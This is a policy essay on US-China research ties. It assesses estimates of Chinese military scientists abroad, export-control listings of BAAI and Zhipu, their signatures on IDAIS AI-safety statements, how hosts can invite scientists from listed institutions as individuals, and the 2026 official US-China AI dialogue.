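Joske's figure of 2,500 depends on several assumptions. A Chinese newspaper claimed in 2013 that the National University of Defense Technology had sent 1,600 scientists abroad "in recent years". Joske assumed this meant since 2007, or about 230 a year, and concluded that the university had sent well over 2,000 by the time he wrote. Its staff accounted for about 80 percent of the army's joint papers with foreigners, so he assumed that they also made up 80 percent of the scientists the army sent abroad, which gave a total of more than 2,500.

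Without his rounding down, the total would be about 3,100. But if "recent years" meant ten years rather than seven, the same method gives about 2,200. He says a second dataset supported his figure, but outsiders can't check this because he withheld the data so that nobody would take the information offline. His estimates for each country are even weaker, because he divided the total according to joint papers and could count a paper twice if it had authors from two foreign countries.

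WSWS (2018), a socialist news site, dismissed the ASPI report as "unsubstantiated assertions and unclear estimates" and linked it to a campaign against Chinese influence in Australia. The complaint about estimates is partly fair, but the charge of unsubstantiated assertions is not, at least for the hidden affiliations, which the report documents with staff pages, conference programmes and papers that anyone can look up. Critics can also point out that the Australian government partly funds ASPI, as WTKR's *Chinese army scientists exploiting Western universities, report says* (2018) disclosed.

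Universities objected more to the conclusion than to the numbers. The University of New South Wales called fears about its intellectual property "entirely unfounded", and Curtin University said its work with Chinese military experts was lawful civilian research. Neither response addressed the scientists who had misled their hosts.

News coverage made the findings sound broader than they were. According to WSWS, Australian newspapers reported that Chinese military scientists "regularly work undercover", although Joske had written that most seemed to be open. The Australian Army Research Centre's short biography, *Alex Joske*, credits the report with having "catalysed legislation in the US Congress". Joske wanted universities to distinguish between the Chinese military and the rest of Chinese science, and warned that failing to do so risked discrediting all research ties with China.

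American policy has since moved towards civilian universities. The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears* reported that the Pentagon had added Fudan, one of China's leading universities, and Shanghai Jiao Tong to its 1286 list. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, counts 88 Chinese institutions on the list. Philip Altbach, a scholar of higher education, told Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* that the erosion of research ties was hurting both countries. Kharon found that Fudan signed a cooperation agreement in July 2025 with a chip company that Washington put on the Entity List two months later. Such links may justify a closer look at a joint project, but they are not evidence that a Fudan professor has hidden anything.

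The wording of papers is an even less reliable guide. In a preliminary sample of computer science papers, Wagner found that "jamming" became about half as common in Chinese papers after 2018, while its use rose sharply worldwide. She suggests that authors were avoiding sensitive terms. But "drone" became about seven times as common in the same Chinese papers, which is odd if that was their aim.

### What different kinds of contact transfer

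A visiting researcher, a co-author, a peer reviewer and a workshop guest each learn different things, and the studies cover some of these roles much better than others.

| Setting | What people can learn from each other | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Months in a laboratory | Practical skills, how to use equipment, and which approaches failed | Joske's cases, mostly about who went and what they worked on |
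| Writing a paper together | Ideas, data and code during the project, though the results usually become public | Counts of joint papers, which show how often people collaborate but not what they learn |
| Peer review | The reviewer sees a manuscript early and the author gets expert criticism | None of these studies measures it |
| A three-day discussion | Opinions, priorities and who can be trusted, plus any unpublished method that somebody explains | Conference programmes, which show only who was due to attend |

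Leaving the Beijing professor out of one workshop would probably have no measurable effect on anyone's publications. The large losses of output after 1914 came when scientists depended on printed journals and meetings, whereas the professor can read most American AI research on the day it goes online. An expert quoted by Tech Monitor made a similar argument about security, that academics publish most AI research openly, so it would reach China even if nobody there worked with Americans.

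The finding that scientists lost track of recent foreign work may be more relevant. A dialogue can give participants information that isn't in papers, such as which dangers the other country's laboratories take seriously and which safety tests they have given up on. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* argues that the United States kept some scientific channels open during the Cold War partly because it valued seeing what its rival could do. That benefit is plausible for AI too, but none of these studies quantifies it.

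On the other side, Joske's evidence about training mostly doesn't apply to three days of policy talks. Hu had enough time in Norway to write five papers with an expert, and nobody could absorb that much in three days. But an engineer can still give away a specific secret in a short meeting. Explaining why an unpublished method works takes only a few minutes, and even learning that it works could save a competent rival months of failed experiments. That risk is just as real with a guest from an unlisted company.

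Joske's evidence about false affiliations does apply, because a scientist can give a false employer for a three-day meeting as easily as for a year's visit. His two dozen cases amount to about 1 percent of his estimated total, but they don't show how common the practice is, because he could count only the people he caught, partly by comparing their writing in English and Chinese.

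## Inviting scientists from listed institutions to AI safety dialogues

In March 2024, three leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent AI researchers in signing a statement on kinds of AI that nobody should build. A year later, the US Commerce Department put BAAI on the Entity List. Anyone inviting those three leaders to a meeting today has to decide whether they can attend as individuals, so BAAI is the closest AI safety has to a test case for this question.

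### The Beijing Academy's listing

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained its March 2025 additions by group and did not mention BAAI by name. BAAI fits best among the 12 organisations that the Bureau linked to users close to China's military industry. The Bureau's claim is about who uses these organisations' work. In the announcement, it gave no evidence about any one of the 12 and did not discuss the conduct of individual researchers.

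Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* that BAAI called the listing a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it. BAAI described itself as a "non-governmental, non-profit research institution" that makes its results open to the world. It had released about 200 models, with nearly 600 million downloads in total.

This doesn't quite answer the charge. An army can download an open model as easily as anyone else, and a non-profit can work for military customers. "Non-governmental" also overstates the independence of an institution that the state supervises. But BAAI's openness helps people who want to talk with its scientists, since the EAR don't cover published work.

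The Wire China predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. The signatures on the IDAIS statements are a limited test of that prediction.

### Who signed the IDAIS statements

At each IDAIS meeting, senior AI scientists from China, the West and elsewhere agree on a short public statement. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

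On the first day of the two-day Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists agreed on "red lines" that would rule out AI systems able to copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day, they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. BAAI helped host the meeting, although IDAIS's page lists no host and shows BAAI's involvement only through its leaders' signatures.

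The page also lists signatories from Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large AI models now known as Z.ai. Commerce put the company on the Entity List in January 2025.

| IDAIS meeting | Signatories from BAAI | Signatories from Zhipu | On the Entity List at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Zhang HongJiang, founding chairman | None | Neither |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Zhang HongJiang; Huang Tiejun, chairman; Wang Zhongyuan, director | Zhang Peng, chief executive | Neither |
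| Venice, September 2024 | Zhang HongJiang; Wang Zhongyuan | Tang Jie, chief scientist | Neither |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | None | None | Both |

Every signature in the table therefore predates the listings, and both organisations were absent from the first meeting afterwards. The listings may explain their absence, but so may a change of partners. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to host the 2025 meeting, and researchers from both signed. However, BAAI's leaders had signed in Venice, where BAAI was not a host, which weakens the second explanation. One meeting is too little evidence to decide between the two.

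The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four conveners among the signatories, which doesn't show whether anyone from BAAI or Zhipu also signed.

A listing doesn't prevent a scientist from signing a public statement with Americans. In September 2025 campaigners launched an appeal for international limits on AI. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* includes Tang Jie, as founder of Z.ai, among the initial signatories. The heads of several American organisations are also on the list.

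Besides the Entity List, the Pentagon's 1286 list also matters to these meetings. Two academics from Fudan University signed the Shanghai statement, and the Pentagon later added Fudan to the list. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. She was the founding chair of CISS at Tsinghua, which the Pentagon had added to the list the month before the Shanghai meeting. IDAIS gives no post beside her name, but it also gives none for a few Western signatories.

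A rule against inviting people from military-linked institutions would also have excluded Americans. The Shanghai signatories included a researcher at Anthropic and an adviser to xAI, and the Pentagon had announced contracts with both American companies earlier that month.

### How the statements print affiliations

IDAIS usually prints a signatory's current posts in full and sometimes adds old ones. It lists Ya-Qin Zhang as a Tsinghua professor and "Former President" of Baidu, and Huang Tiejun as BAAI's chairman and a professor at Peking University. There is no note on whether people signed in a personal capacity. The only footnote in the full London statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), defines "non-state actors".

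Other organisers do add a note about affiliations. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on biosecurity risks* says that affiliations "are listed for identification only, and do not imply institutional endorsement". Its signatories include Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who have both signed IDAIS statements too. Chinese scientists at state institutions can evidently accept such a note, so IDAIS could probably add one without losing signatures.

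### The argument for inviting individuals

Suppose that the hosts in California want someone from BAAI at their workshop. They can honestly call it an invitation to an individual if four things are true:

1. The exchange is lawful.
2. The hosts chose the guest for expertise.
3. The guest does not speak for the employer.
4. Onlookers can tell that the guest and the employer are different.

Supporters of stricter controls are likely to dispute the claim about lawfulness, or at least say it misses the point. When Commerce announced the March 2025 listings, Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We will not allow adversaries to exploit American technology to bolster their own militaries." Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, called the Entity List a tool to "identify and cut off" such adversaries. Neither was talking about workshops, but someone who shares their view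 could argue that hosts defeat the list's purpose if they obey its wording while teaching a listed laboratory how Americans test their models. This worry is serious in AI safety, because a good test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network may come close to instructions for making it do so.

This justifies dropping some sessions, but not excluding the guest from all of them. The details of that test would be just as dangerous if shared with an engineer from an unlisted company. Discussing which risks deserve a treaty gives BAAI nothing that Commerce controls. The government could have restricted dealings with BAAI much more broadly, as it does for parties on the SDN list. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, has suggested that cooperation between the two governments might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China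 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Private hosts could adopt the same limit and plan the programme around it, which would keep the exchange lawful when it could otherwise easily become unlawful.

### Expertise and rank

The IDAIS signatures cast doubt on whether organisers choose guests for their expertise. BAAI's signatories were its founding chairman, chairman and director, and Zhipu's were its chief executive and chief scientist, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory's were research scientists. A critic could fairly say that the organisers wanted BAAI represented and so invited the people who ran it.

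One of the best security arguments for talking to Chinese experts makes this worse. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, favours official talks because they show Americans where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

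Chu makes a sensible case for government talks. But hosts who use the same argument to justify an unofficial workshop are inviting the guest as a source of information about the guest's employer, and a Chinese official who reads that argument has a reason to refuse the guest permission to travel. The hosts can't tell the guest that only the science matters while telling the American public that the guest will help them learn about Chinese laboratories.

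Expertise and employment are hard to separate, because people often learn to test large models by working somewhere that has them. Hosts can check their motives by asking whether they would still want the guest if the guest moved to an unlisted university next month. They should still want a researcher who has published good work on testing models. If they would lose interest in a director because they mainly want influence over BAAI's plans, they may still have good reasons to invite the director, but they should describe the invitation as engagement with BAAI.

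A guest's rank matters even more to the claim that the guest does not speak for the employer. A statement calling for limits on AI development would affect BAAI's own work on models. When BAAI's director signs it under that title, readers can reasonably suppose that BAAI agrees. That inference would be much weaker for a staff researcher, who has no authority to commit BAAI to anything.

The organisers' hopes for influence add to the difficulty. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an announcement about the Venice meeting, quotes Ya-Qin Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, have used IDAIS statements in drawing up policies and regulations. Zhang is a convener, so he is not a neutral witness. Still, if officials pay attention to a statement partly because of the signatories' posts, a critic can argue that they signed in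 a "personal capacity" in name only.

Officials may listen to a scientist because of her job, but she can still tell them what she actually thinks. State control over travel and speech makes it harder to know whether she is doing so, but it doesn't make everything she says an official statement. Her claim to speak for herself is plausible if she is a researcher who comes without instructions, but weak if she is a chairman or director.

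### What onlookers see

Hosts have the least control over what onlookers believe, and the coverage of IDAIS is not encouraging. Tsinghua IIIS's headline about the London statement puts "Tsinghua experts" first, which lets the university share the credit for what its professors signed. The same article calls the Safe AI Forum group that visited Tsinghua in March 2026 a delegation, although the Forum represents no country.

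The first IDAIS meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, but Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit that same week. The error makes the meeting look more official than it was. Noema is a friendly magazine, and its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting, so it was unusually well placed to get the location right. A congressional investigator with less interest in IDAIS is unlikely to be more careful.

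Organisers can't make everybody understand the distinction, and it would be unreasonable to ask them to. A Baidu engineer on holiday in California is there as a private person, even if a hostile journalist writes otherwise. A fairer version of the fourth claim is that readers can find out from the programme and the statement who invited the guest, who paid, where the guest works and in what capacity the guest signed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's note gives part of this information in one sentence. IDAIS's list shows where most signatories work, but not in what capacity they signed.

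### Design choices for organisers

The host should invite the scientist by name. If the host asks BAAI to "send someone", BAAI chooses the guest and may well give that person instructions. The invitation should also say that the scientist can't send a substitute. A university or learned society makes a better host than a company with unreleased models, because it has less to leak and can more easily explain why it wants the guest.

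The listed institution should not host or pay for the dialogue, or display its logo there. Under the Entity List, this is mainly a matter of credibility, since an onlooker who sees BAAI's logo on the programme will reasonably conclude that BAAI is taking part. Meeting in BAAI's building would also create a legal problem, because any controlled technology the Americans discussed there would be an export to China.

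Who should pay for the guest's travel is a harder question. It is better for the hosts to pay for the flight, but a Chinese university may insist on paying for its own staff, and losing a good guest over an economy ticket seems excessive. The hosts can let the university pay and publish who paid for each participant's travel.

Hosts should print all of each participant's affiliations in full, so Huang Tiejun would appear under both BAAI and Peking University. They should add that participants attended and signed in a personal capacity and that their employers have not endorsed the statement. Hosts should also ask all participants about defence funding, because a note on military links that covered only the Chinese guests would reflect the hosts' assumptions more than the participants' actual ties.

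When a guest comes from a listed institution, it is often better to hold technical sessions in public and policy discussions in private, the reverse of the usual arrangement. A technical talk is legally safe if it meets IEEE's test for an open meeting, and people discuss policy more frankly in private. Unpublished technical work that would be dangerous to make public belongs in neither session, because IEEE still kept Huawei's engineers out of closed technical discussions.

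If government officials will attend, invited scientists should know before they accept. The scientists at IDAIS drafted their statements before meeting the officials. This order is worth copying, because a scientist from a state institution will probably find it harder to disagree with a draft when a vice-minister is in the room.

Hosts should search the government lists for the guest and the employer, which takes a few minutes. They should also screen the session's content, which takes longer because somebody who understands the rules has to look through slides, code and planned demonstrations. A licence is the last resort. Commerce would probably refuse one for a BAAI employee, so it is usually better to change the session.

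### One invitation from start to finish

Suppose the California workshop takes place in April 2027, and the Beijing professor holds a chair at an unlisted university and also leads a paid research group at BAAI.

In December the hosts write down why they want the professor. The group has published tests of whether openly available models can help people carry out cyberattacks. In London the IDAIS signatories recommended that leading AI countries build their own capacity to run such tests, and gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. The hosts decide that they would still invite the professor if the BAAI post ended tomorrow. They keep the note in case a reporter asks.

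Their lawyer searches the lists for the professor's name and finds nothing. But the lawyer treats the professor as an employee of BAAI, which is on the Entity List. Until the lawyer has read BAAI's entry closely, the hosts assume that a licence is required for every item subject to the EAR.

The hosts send the letter in January, addressed to the professor alone. They explain that they are inviting the professor because of the published tests, that the professor will speak for nobody else, and that all the technical material at the workshop will already be public. They will pay for the flight and hotel and publish a list of participants with all their posts. Signing the final statement is optional. In the letter, the hosts also ask all guests, including the Americans, whether they need anyone's approval to attend and whether they will have instructions on what to say. Guests may answer by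 phone or not at all.

The professor applies for permission to travel, and BAAI asks for the programme. The hosts send the same version everyone else receives. BAAI then proposes that a vice-president come instead and offers to sponsor the dinner. The hosts thank BAAI and decline both. If BAAI replies that only the vice-president may travel, the hosts have lost their individual guest. They could then hold a separate meeting and describe it as a meeting with BAAI, but they shouldn't give the vice-president the professor's place under the label "personal capacity".

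Suppose instead that the professor gets permission and applies for a business visa. In March a reviewer goes through the slides. The talk about a paper already online can stay. An American team had planned to explain an unpublished method for getting chatbots to help with pathogens. The team doesn't want to publish the method, so it replaces the talk with ten minutes on how serious the weakness is and which kinds of model seem to have it. Another speaker wants to show a new model live, but the hosts drop the demonstration because the developer can't confirm that foreign guests may use it.

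Every badge at the workshop shows only a name, and the printed participant list gives both of the professor's posts. On the second afternoon, someone asks an American engineer how an unpublished test generates its attacks. The chair says the answer will have to wait for the paper and moves on. The hosts had agreed on this reply beforehand and told every speaker about it, so the professor has no reason to take it personally.

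The participants finish a draft statement on the last morning. The professor asks for two days to think about it, perhaps to consult someone in Beijing. The hosts give everyone the same two days and don't ask whom the professor called. If the professor signs, the statement lists the professor's name with both posts and the sentence about personal capacity. If not, the statement goes out without the name, and the hosts don't comment on the reasons.

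A week later BAAI announces on its website that it has "joined" the statement. The hosts write to BAAI to ask for a correction and publish a short note saying that no institution signed. BAAI may not make the correction, but reporters can quote the note.

The hosts in this example do not apply for an export licence, because they have arranged the programme so that nothing requiring one reaches the professor. To do this, they drop one technical talk and one demonstration. If those were the main reason for the workshop, it would have been better to keep them and meet the professor another time.

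### The official US-China dialogue

During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the Chinese and U.S. governments agreed to hold their own talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

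Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and made the talks more formal. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

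Whether the dialogue has met since then depends on whether a leaders' summit counts. On 17 November the governments still hadn't announced a date for the next exchange. Two days later Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer coordination on security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate November session. The officials have held at least one AI session, but it came before the September agreement.

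The official talks could make an unofficial invitation seem unnecessary, because Washington can now ask Beijing what it thinks about AI risks. Bessent expects the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to what the Californian hosts want to discuss. A critic could add that officials, unlike thirty academics in a seminar room, can authorise their own disclosures and protect secrets.

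But the governments have left a lot of the technical work undone. They haven't said publicly what counts as a reportable incident or who would staff the channel. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice, so one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Scientists could draft such criteria, test them on past incidents and publish the result without committing either government. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. An official dialogue tied to trade talks may not build that habit if the trade talks go badly.

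The official channel also makes it easier to invite people as individuals. Before it existed, organisers had more reason to treat a well-connected Chinese scientist as a substitute for an official. Now they can choose a guest who knows how to test models, even one without government contacts. However, a scientist who advises the Chinese side of the official talks may arrive with positions to defend, so hosts should ask both Chinese and American guests whether they advise their side.

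On balance, the official dialogue seems to strengthen the case for unofficial meetings on technical definitions and safety tests. It adds less to the case for inviting someone from BAAI, because plenty of Chinese experts at unlisted institutions could help define a serious incident and are simpler to invite. The hosts need the BAAI professor only if the professor knows something relevant that the others don't, such as how an openly released model behaves after thousands of people have modified it.

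The dialogue also doesn't give private hosts any legal permission. In the same week as the Shenzhen summit, Commerce tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. Bessent defended both the chip restrictions and the agreement on military AI in the same interview, and said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models. The administration evidently sees no contradiction between talking to China about AI and restricting what Chinese laboratories can get, so Commerce would probably be unsympathetic to a host who cited the dialogue as a reason to relax the screening.
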